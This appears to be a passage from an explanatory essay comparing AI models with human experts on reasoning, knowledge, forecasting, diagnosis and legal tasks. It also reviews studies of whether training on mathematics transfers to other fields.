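*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models revise their conclusions when they should, using invented words so that models cannot rely on memory. In a simplified example, the model is told that kitylus are normally atools and that Deraw is a kitylu, and should conclude that Deraw is an atool. It then receives more facts one at a time, each of which may support the conclusion, defeat it or be irrelevant. After each fact, the model must say whether the conclusion still holds and, in the harder type of problem,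 whether the fact strengthened or weakened it.

On those harder problems, GPT-5.1 answered correctly about 97% of the time when new evidence supported its current belief, but only 3.5% of the time when the evidence should have changed its answer from yes to no. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of such facts as weakening the conclusion but withdrew the conclusion in only 20% of cases. It seems to have understood the evidence without acting on it, although the labels were less reliable than they seem. Several other models became much worse at judging whether a fact weakened the conclusion when Sadhu and colleagues asked that question first.

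The better models ignored irrelevant facts more reliably. In problems with branching trees of categories, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after more than a third of irrelevant updates, while GPT-5.1 did so after fewer than 1%. This is only weak evidence that GPT-5.1 recognised the updates as irrelevant, because a model that rarely changes its answer will do well on irrelevant facts anyway.

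None of the nine models is among the strongest available today, and extended reasoning can make a large difference. It reduced Qwen3-32B's gap in accuracy between supporting and defeating evidence from 67 percentage points to about one. The experiment did not test people, who also tend to discount evidence against what they already believe. It therefore shows that a model can fail to draw the right conclusion even when given every relevant fact, but not that models do this more than humans or that the problem will persist.

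Recognising that knowledge is missing is harder to test. People often infer that something is false because they would know if it were true, as when you conclude that you have no sister. The inference works only if your knowledge of the subject is complete. If a patient's notes don't mention foreign travel, you can't tell from them whether the patient stayed at home or the doctor forgot to ask.

### When background knowledge misleads

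In logic, background knowledge can do harm. Here are two arguments that Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, use as examples:

- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.
- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.

The argument about roses is invalid, since its premises would still hold if roses were cows. The argument about whales is valid, although its conclusion and one of its premises are false. A content effect occurs when an argument's believability sways people's judgment of its logic. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025)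 cites several studies that found similar effects in language models, including one by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues in 2024.

Poddar and colleagues gave 160 such arguments to 14 models. They measured the gap in accuracy between arguments where logic and believability agree and arguments where they conflict. The gap was under two points for the four best models and 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.6% of all the arguments correctly.

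The large gaps are less informative than they look. The researchers counted nonsense conclusions about "blargs" and "zimons" as unbelievable, so most arguments in the "agree" group were invalid and most in the "conflict" group were valid. Their totals imply that a program that rejected every argument without reading it would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B did reject most arguments, including 84% of the valid ones. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a 2026 competition whose measure avoids this problem by balancing valid against invalid arguments and plausible against implausible ones. The problem doesn't affect the result for the best models, because they got nearly everything right. On simple arguments of this kind, they are almost certainly less biased than most people.

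That success may not extend to all reasoning puzzles. The Wason selection task shows four cards, say A, K, 4 and 7, and asks which ones you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4. Models may reproduce the answer from their training text. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes groups of models that were given initial beliefs about the task and then discussed it. In a version of the puzzle with the same logic but no memorable answer, groups of reasoning models still agreed, mostly on the wrong cards.

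Longer reasoning does not reliably reduce bias either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with ordinary models from the same families on 30 items, and found no evidence that the reasoning models were less biased. Their answers tended to lean away from the typical human error, except in anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number just mentioned.

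A model can also apply formal logic too strictly for everyday reasoning. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) collects arguments on which formal logic and ordinary judgment disagree. For example, classical logic lets you conclude from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside, but almost nobody would say so in conversation. Reasoning models accepted nearly all the arguments of this form. Ordinary models that wrote out their steps were often closer to everyday judgment, even when they shared a base model with the reasoning models.

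These answers can't all fairly be called mistakes, because the models were asked whether one statement "follows from" another, and a logician would have answered as they did. The labels for everyday judgment also came from the researchers and the literature, not from a large sample of people. The stronger evidence is that two open-weight OpenAI models gave the formal-logic answer about as often as the everyday one even when the instructions asked for an everyday interpretation.

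A good reasoner taking a logic test sets aside background knowledge and judges only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Clinical work calls for the opposite habit, using background knowledge to reject an argument whose conclusion is incredible and then looking for the false premise. An analyst has to judge which habit a situation calls for, and high scores on logic tests are evidence only of the first.

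### Is the difference only one of degree?

In early 2025, Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is It That People Do?* listed abilities that AI seemed to lack, among them judgment, ignoring distractions and knowing what one doesn't know. It opened with Jack Morris's remark that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston. A mathematician replied in the comments that proving the Riemann hypothesis would also require all of these abilities. The commenter's example was Fermat's Last Theorem. Fermat could state it in a line, but the known proof needs several theories that did not exist until two or three centuries later.

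This is a good objection to the usual contrast. Fodor's first claim holds for the search for a proof, since any part of mathematics may turn out to bear on any other. Tim Gowers's "nose" for promising approaches is also a kind of tacit knowledge. Models that have settled famous open problems must have found relevant ideas in an enormous literature. That is strong evidence that machines can handle relevance to some extent, but weaker evidence that they handle it as people do. The commenter allowed that AI might succeed by brute force instead. And when Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, a mathematician had chosen the approach.

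The search for a proof therefore differs only in degree from the search involved in analysis that needs broad background knowledge. Mathematicians have also written down much more of what a search needs than nurses or hospital analysts have. But judging the result requires different things in the two cases. Lean can check a step in a proof using only the definitions and earlier results that the step relies on. A doctor judging another doctor's diagnosis needs much the same background knowledge as the first, and may overlook the same things.

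Missing knowledge is also often harder to notice in analysis than in a proof. A mathematician who lacks a necessary idea usually can't finish the proof, and knows it, whereas an analyst who lacks a necessary fact often still reaches a plausible conclusion. Before the doctor asked about travel, the diagnosis of flu fitted every fact in the notes, and nothing in them suggested malaria.

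## How does AI compare with experts on questions that need broad knowledge?

Doctors and analysts overlook things too, so AI could have all the weaknesses just described and still outperform them. Researchers can test this by giving AI and people questions whose answers are already known or soon will be, drawn from academic subjects, world affairs, medicine and law. The results depend heavily on which people took part, and some of the best-known tests had no human participants.

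### Academic knowledge

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly a thousand experts. Test-takers must, for example, say how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports and translate a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone. Mathematics makes up 41% of the test, and the humanities and social sciences only 9%.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report that OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of early 2025, answered 8.0% of the benchmark's questions correctly. GPT-5, released later that year, got 25.3%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% with tools, a score published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

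The early scores understate how much knowledge the models of 2025 had. The organisers accepted a question only if leading models failed it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models and succeeded about 13,000 times. Scores on a test built from models' failures have to start near zero, and a new model that fails on different questions will score higher even if its knowledge is no greater. Most of the climb to 74% is surely real, but some of it comes from this selection.

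Nobody has published a score for people taking the whole exam. Every question has at least one expert who could answer it, so experts as a group would get nearly everything right. A single expert would do far worse, since someone who knows hummingbird anatomy is unlikely to read Palmyrene. Fable 5.2 therefore almost certainly knows more of this material than any living person. The exam has too few questions on any one speciality to show whether it knows more about hummingbirds than an ornithologist does.

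Some of the official answers are also wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions with outside experts and several AI models. It confirmed 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left the other 689 undecided. It tried corrections only in mathematics, the sciences and computing, so many of the undecided questions may be fine. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version. Because AI models helped find the errors, the corrections could favour answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

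The exam's makers have since released a refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 questions that mainly test reasoning and 500 that mainly test knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ran it in October without giving the models tools.

| Model | Reasoning questions | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% |

We would expect this pattern if training has improved reasoning faster than it has added knowledge. The pattern does not prove this, because the knowledge questions might be more obscure, and without human scores we cannot tell how large the gap would be for experts. A search engine would also help more when a model lacks a fact than when it lacks an idea. On the original exam, tools raised the score of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, from 56.8% to 64.7%.

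The exam's public questions and answers have been online since early 2025, so a model may have seen them in training or, if it has search tools, may find them during the test. This problem is called contamination. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of Anthropic's testing, the company blocked known sources that discuss the exam, had another model read every transcript for signs of a copied answer, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. These steps deal with copying during the test but not with anything the model memorised earlier. To detect this, the exam's organisers hold back a private set of questions. A model that does much better on the public set has probably memorised some of it. Some of the official answers are also wrong, and a model that repeatedly gives those answers has probably seen them.

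### Guessing when ignorant

Experts can say when they don't know something. The exam does not reward this, but AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, does. It has 3,000 factual questions on a wide range of topics, which the firm keeps private. Models get no tools and may decline to answer. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its overall index counts both correct answers and declining to guess.

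The firm measures restraint with what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the share of questions a model guessed at, out of those it did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (all questions − right answers).

The rate is easily mistaken for the share of a model's answers that are false. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. Its rate is 24 ÷ 40 = 60%, but only 24 of its 84 answers, or 29%, are false. Model B answers 40 correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 54. Its rate is 6 ÷ 60 = 10%, and 13% of its answers are false. Model A would score higher on a quiz, but model B may be the better choice in a hospital because fewer of its answers are false.

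Real models differ about as much as these two. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In late October the firm had measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, but only 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra also ranks second in correct answers, behind Fable 5.2. Having broad knowledge and recognizing its limits are evidently different abilities, and a developer can improve the first without improving the second.

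The low rates for Google's models show that bluffing is not inherent to the technology. But AA-Omniscience tests the easier half of the skill, because each question specifies the fact the model needs. The doctor in the malaria example had to notice a missing fact that nobody had asked about. Experts also guess, but there is no human baseline here either, so we don't know how often they would guess on these questions.

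### Forecasting world events

Forecasting is a better test of analysis because nobody can have memorised the answer to a question about next month, and a forecaster has to decide which of many facts matter. Researchers can also compare AI with superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. Each question is scored as the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose the questions are whether a central bank will cut interest rates this month and whether a certain government will fall. The bank cuts rates and the government survives.

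- The first forecaster said 80% and 30%, and scores ((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) ÷ 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065.
- The second said 100% and 60%, and scores ((1 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)²) ÷ 2 = (0 + 0.36) ÷ 2 = 0.18.

The second forecaster was perfect on the bank but lost far more on the government than the first lost on both. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

AI was well behind the experts until recently. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Measured by Brier score, the best models did better than the site's crowd of users but clearly worse than a group of superforecasters.

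A year later, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute runs ForecastBench, which regularly gives AI systems new questions about the future. Software generates the "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The "market" questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events.

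The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards anything old or irrelevant, collects forecasts from several models and uses another to weigh their reasoning. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. On market questions alone, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no system had done before.

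Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. They and today's AI systems have therefore answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

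Superforecasters also said in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many of the questions concern weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data helps AI more than judgment does. They added that several AI systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually get a good score by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky high score, the chance of at least one such score would be 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%.

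Early results have misled people before. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table of dataset questions in March 2026, but only one still did by April. At that time the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions was about 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its criticism of the 2024 baseline is right.

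Metaculus runs a contest that avoids this problem, because professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant win for professionals? |
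|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Working as a team, the best bots matched the professional forecasters in the summer, when the gap was so small that chance alone would produce a larger one 93.5% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The team result also depended on choosing the right bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

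Results from an open tournament are similar. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the Metaculus Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had estimated that the best AI was slightly behind the best professionals and would catch up in about six months.

De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. One reason was that they seemed unable to produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He now thinks their success on open mathematics problems has removed that doubt. The forecasting results partly support this inference from mathematics to broader analysis, because bots improved greatly between mid-2025 and spring 2026, when AI mathematics was also advancing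 quickly.

The same generation of models that settled problems no mathematician could solve has only matched good forecasters. One reason may be that the future is partly unpredictable. No forecaster can expect to call more than half of fair coin tosses correctly, so the best people may already be close to the limit on some questions. If so, the models could be more able than the best forecasters and still get equal scores in any forecasting contest.

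### Hurricanes

AI is ahead of experts in one kind of forecasting, but its lead has little to do with reasoning. Google DeepMind has built a model that predicts the paths and strength of hurricanes. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Michael Lowry (2026) compared it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, which experts write. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts did, by as much as 30% five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

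The center's forecasters are an unusually strong human baseline because they are specialists, do this work every day, and can see the AI model's prediction before they issue their own. They would have predicted storm paths more accurately if they had copied the model more often. Similarly, the clinicians in Paul Meehl's work were less accurate than simple formulas. However, the comparison covers few storms from only part of one season, so the size of the model's lead could change.

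Conventional weather models use the equations of physics to calculate how air will move. DeepMind's model instead learned from decades of weather records and the tracks of thousands of past storms. It can't prove a theorem or discuss a hospital's death rate. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe air as well as water, contributed nothing to DeepMind's model. Hurricanes suit machine learning because they have a long record and the outcome of every forecast is known within days. AI can therefore overtake experts in a field without being good at mathematics, just as Deep Blue overtook chess experts without being good at anything else.

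### Diagnosis

Medicine has produced some of the most lopsided results, mostly on written cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested AI and doctors on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI or the doctor began with a short description of a patient, then had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. This is more realistic than starting with a summary of every relevant fact, because deciding what to ask is part of the task. A system built on OpenAI's o3 correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of the cases, while 21 practising doctors from the US and Britain averaged 20%.

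The doctors worked without colleagues, search engines or reference books, and most were generalists. The journal publishes these cases because they are puzzling, and a generalist who met one in practice would look things up and send the patient to a specialist. The comparison shows that AI has far broader medical knowledge than a doctor has in memory, but not how AI compares with a hospital team. The cases are also a poor guide to everyday practice, in which most patients have common illnesses and some have nothing wrong with them.

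Peter Brodeur and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary medical work in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, first released in 2024 and later extended with real emergency patients. They gave o1 and two experienced doctors the text of the records for fewer than 80 patients at a Boston hospital, as the records stood at three points between arrival and admission. Other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing who had made them. On arrival, when the records contained the least information, o1 gave the right diagnosis or something very close for about two-thirds of the patients, compared with about half for each doctor. The gap was narrower by admission.

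The records were real and untidy, and o1 was compared with two doctors who do this work. But somebody had already examined the patients and decided what to write down, and neither o1 nor the two doctors could look at a patient or ask about a trip to Ghana. The sample was also small. Current models are much stronger than o1, which dates from 2024, so AI is probably better than the typical doctor by now at diagnosis from a written record. Comparisons of this kind can't show whether it is also better at diagnosis that starts with a patient in a waiting room.

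The largest study in ordinary clinics tested clinicians working with AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues, covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an OpenAI model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Reviewers found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without the model. The model evidently flagged things that clinicians had missed, but the clinicians collected the information and could overrule the model.

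### Legal analysis

How AI compares with lawyers depends on the task. AI is good at looking up the law. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison on about 200 legal research questions. Four AI products, including ChatGPT, scored between 74% and 78% overall, and practising lawyers working without AI scored 69%. In the company's February 2025 comparison, lawyers did better at marking up changes to contracts and finding information in company filings, but AI has improved so much since then that they may no longer be ahead. Both comparisons used well-defined questions, whereas a client usually arrives with a story and doesn't know which parts of it matter.

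Machines beat experts at predicting court decisions long before language models existed. Theodore Ruger and colleagues, in *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (2004), compared a simple statistical model with legal scholars and lawyers who specialised in the subjects at issue. The model used six facts about each case, such as which lower court it came from, and none of the legal arguments. It correctly predicted 75% of the US Supreme Court's decisions in one term, while the experts got 59% right. Since the model did this without any legal reasoning, success at predicting judges is weak evidence of skill at legal reasoning.

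There is no agreed standard for good legal judgment. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war-crimes case that about thirty US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent favoured him. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. People who think judges should apply the rules will prefer GPT-4o's decisions, and people who think judges should soften harsh rules will prefer the human judges' decisions. More data would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what judges should do.

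### From exam questions to practice

Much of the gap between performance on exams and performance in practice comes from the difficulty of getting the facts to the person or machine that has to use them. To measure this, Andrew Bean and colleagues wrote ten medical scenarios for *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) and gave them to three language models, which identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. They then asked 1,298 members of the public to imagine themselves in those scenarios and consult one of the same models. These people identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, no better than a group who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

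The models had the necessary knowledge, but users often left out relevant symptoms and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. A good doctor expects patients to leave out symptoms and asks about them. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are all now outdated, and newer ones may ask better questions. Written exams can't test whether they do, because the exam questions already include the relevant facts.

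Long documents cause a milder version of the same difficulty, because the document contains the facts but the model has to find them. GDP.pdf is a benchmark of 100 tasks in ten fields, and each task is based on a long PDF. In October 2026 the best score Artificial Analysis measured was 33%, under a rule that an answer must satisfy every item on the marking list. Busy professionals might well score low under the same rule, but nobody has reported how they would do.

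Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI and judged the results by a stricter human standard, what Epoch AI expects of its employees. None of the six met that standard, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI ability.

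## Does training a model on mathematics improve its reasoning elsewhere?

AI improved at forecasting and diagnosis over the same years as it improved at mathematics, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Leading companies train each new model on mathematics, programming, medicine and much else, and outsiders can't tell what each part contributed. To isolate the effect of mathematics, several teams since 2025 have trained a copy of a downloadable model on mathematics alone and compared it with the original in other subjects. Their results conflict, in one case for the same model and nearly the same problems.

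### Reward and imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began with more than 20 downloadable models that other people had already trained to reason. They sorted their tests into mathematics, other reasoning (such as programming, science questions and planning) and tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions). To measure transfer, they worked out each model's relative gain on each test:

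relative gain = (score after training − score before) ÷ score before.

They then averaged these gains within each group and calculated a Transferability Index:

index = (average gain outside mathematics ÷ average gain in mathematics) × 100.

An index of 50 means scores elsewhere rose half as much, in relative terms, as scores in mathematics. A negative index normally means scores elsewhere fell. Models trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct answers, had higher indices than models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches them to imitate worked solutions. But the models also differed in size, data and developer.

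Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained one copy with RL and another to imitate a larger Qwen model's solutions. Both copies used the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems and no other data.

| Test | Original | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
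| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

Both copies became far better at mathematics, and both improved at science. The RL copy kept or improved its other skills, while the SFT copy lost many of them, which researchers call forgetting. One example is a request for an email telling a boss that the user is quitting. Training had changed the rank, among possible next words, of only 14 words or word fragments in the RL copy's reply, compared with 158 in an SFT copy's reply. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "maybe", because the SFT copy deliberated over the email as it would over a hard math problem.

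*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar difference within mathematics. Researchers trained a model to find counterexamples, and the skill carried over to standard mathematics tests only after the reinforcement learning (RL) stage.

The index is unstable because it divides by the original model's score, so the raw scores are a better guide to these results. Calculated from the published scores, the RL copy's index for other reasoning is about 84, though the paper reports 79.6. Most of that comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the original model scored 10.7% and the RL copy 65.4%. Without ACPBench, the index drops to 15. A later team measured the same original model at 54.3% on ACPBench, so the low starting score probably reflected the test conditions more than the model's planning ability.

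The index also divides by the gain in mathematics. A third copy imitated solutions written without long reasoning. Its scores on the tasks that need little reasoning fell by 45% on average, compared with 65% for the SFT copy in the table. Yet its index was −250, compared with −41 for the SFT copy, only because it had improved less at mathematics.

### Which fields gain?

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic about RL in *Breaking Barriers*. They trained one copy of a small model (1.5 billion weights) on mathematics, another on programming, and a third on a mixture of other subjects that require knowledge, using 40,000 problems for each. The mathematics copy improved at mathematics and programming but got worse overall on tests of law, finance, medicine and checking facts against tables.

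That decline was uneven. The mathematics copy scored about the same on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks (58.6% before training, 58.5% after), and slightly better on questions about medical research papers. It lost 2.8 percentage points on medical exam questions and 7.3 on a finance test. In a longer run of mathematics training, the gap between that subject and others widened. After 100 steps the model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere, and after 1,200 steps it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5.

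Hu and colleagues think RL transfers between fields that use similar patterns of reasoning. To measure similarity, they had one AI model solve 1,470 tasks and another label each step as planning, calculating, checking and so on. Mathematics and programming had the most similar mix of steps.

A simpler explanation is that the small model didn't know enough. It got 26% on the medical exam questions, not far above chance, and practising equations wouldn't teach it which drug treats which disease. The copy that practised on knowledge questions supports this explanation. It also got worse on the knowledge tests, falling from 52.0% to 41.4% on the finance test, although it earned much more reward on its practice problems. Since even practice on knowledge questions didn't help, it's hard to conclude much from the failure of mathematics practice.

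Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, reached a different conclusion about which fields benefit from training on others. They built GURU, a collection of 92,000 automatically checkable problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables. They used RL to train copies of two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, each on 3,000 problems from a single field.

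Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the models were trained on another field, while scores in logic, simulation and tables rose mainly when the models were trained on those fields directly. The GURU team attributes this to the Qwen models' earlier training on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, which meant that almost any training in reasoning helped them use that knowledge. On this view, training on mathematics helps a model in fields it already knows well, whether or not they resemble mathematics.

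Logic is the most surprising example because it seems so close to mathematics. The GURU team tested Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL, two models with 32 billion weights that other developers had trained mainly on mathematics. Both scored about 1% on logic grid puzzles, while the team's own model of the same size, whose training included such puzzles, scored 45%.

Training on harder problems can also transfer less well. When the GURU team switched from a mixture of mathematics problems to mostly difficult ones, the 7-billion-parameter model gained about six points on two mathematics competitions but lost nine on an easy programming test.

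Two later experiments suggest that how a model practises can matter as much as the subject. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), small models answered questions on programming or science while a stronger model corrected them word by word. The small models got better at mathematics without seeing any mathematics questions, because the corrections reflected the stronger model's ability.

*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bears more directly on analysis that needs background knowledge. It compares several ways of training models on mathematics. A model that learned to find and use information for itself gained 1.7 points on a test of searching for information and 2.3 on a test of learning from unfamiliar material. Models that practised with a fixed set of retrieved material did worse on the search test than the untrained model. The gains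 are small, but they come from the sort of skill that analysts need when a file is incomplete.

### Better answers or better formatting?

Some reported transfer comes from a change in how models format their answers, not from better reasoning. The programs that score these tests usually look for the answer in a particular place, and models trained on mathematics learn to put their final answer in a box, as mathematicians do. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about how fast Anna ran. The original model wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the model trained with reinforcement learning put "B" in a box. Both were right, but a scorer that reads only boxes would mark the original model wrong.

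Lyu took the answers of several original and RL models and scored them again with a program that accepts an answer in either form. On 500 science questions of this kind, the usual scorer showed one model gaining 30.6 points from training in mathematics. The fairer scorer showed a gain of 9.8. Format therefore accounted for

(30.6 − 9.8) ÷ 30.6 ≈ 68%

of the reported improvement. Across four pairs of models with 7 billion weights and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain shrank from 22.5 points to 4.0, and format accounted for 82% of the total. When other AI models read the answers instead, the figure was 77%.

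Lyu chose the prompts and used some of the scorers on tests that the scorers' makers had not used them for, so the 82% doesn't apply directly to published results. On a pair of models with 32 billion weights, format accounted for almost none of the gain. The remaining four points also suggest that the smaller models improved slightly outside mathematics.

Still, format would explain some results that are otherwise hard to believe. Hu and colleagues also compared 18 existing RL models with their originals. One original, built for programming, solved 0.5% of a set of easy programming problems, while its RL version solved 76.8%. The original could probably already program, but not in a form the scorer recognised. The poor logic scores of Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL may have a similar cause, since the GURU team had trained its model to answer such puzzles in the expected form.

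Formatting can also make losses look worse. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50%. Huan and colleagues' SFT copy scored 2.3%, too low to be explained by not knowing the answers. Presumably it had stopped giving a clear yes or no. That is a fault in a product, but it doesn't mean the copy had lost the ability to tell true from false.

### One set of problems, two models

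In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), a separate team from the one behind GURU, trained models from two companies on the same mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT each received 200 steps of RL on 48,000 problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
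|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | +18.8 | +2.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| CodeContests (programming) | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −6.6 | −1.2 |
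| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | −6.7 | −1.0 |

On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one of the two models improved and the other got worse. Both improved on only two, a programming test and a test of answering questions about a passage. Both got worse on the other four, including two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Gemma's results are a weaker test of transfer than Qwen's because Gemma learned so little mathematics. Gemma was also a chat model that could already follow instructions, whereas Qwen had only had its basic training, so the two differed in training as well as maker. Some of the opposite changes in score were tiny. On healthcare exams, for example, Qwen rose by 0.9 points and Gemma fell by 0.5. On six of the eight tests, however, both models' scores changed by more than two points.

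Qwen's losses also conflict with the results of the earlier experiment on the same model. When Huan and colleagues trained it with RL on nearly the same problems, its score rose by five points on HaluEval and by 0.8 on IFEval. In the later experiment, both scores fell by more than six points. The two laboratories' conflicting results suggest that details of the training or testing can determine whether training on mathematics appears to help or hurt.

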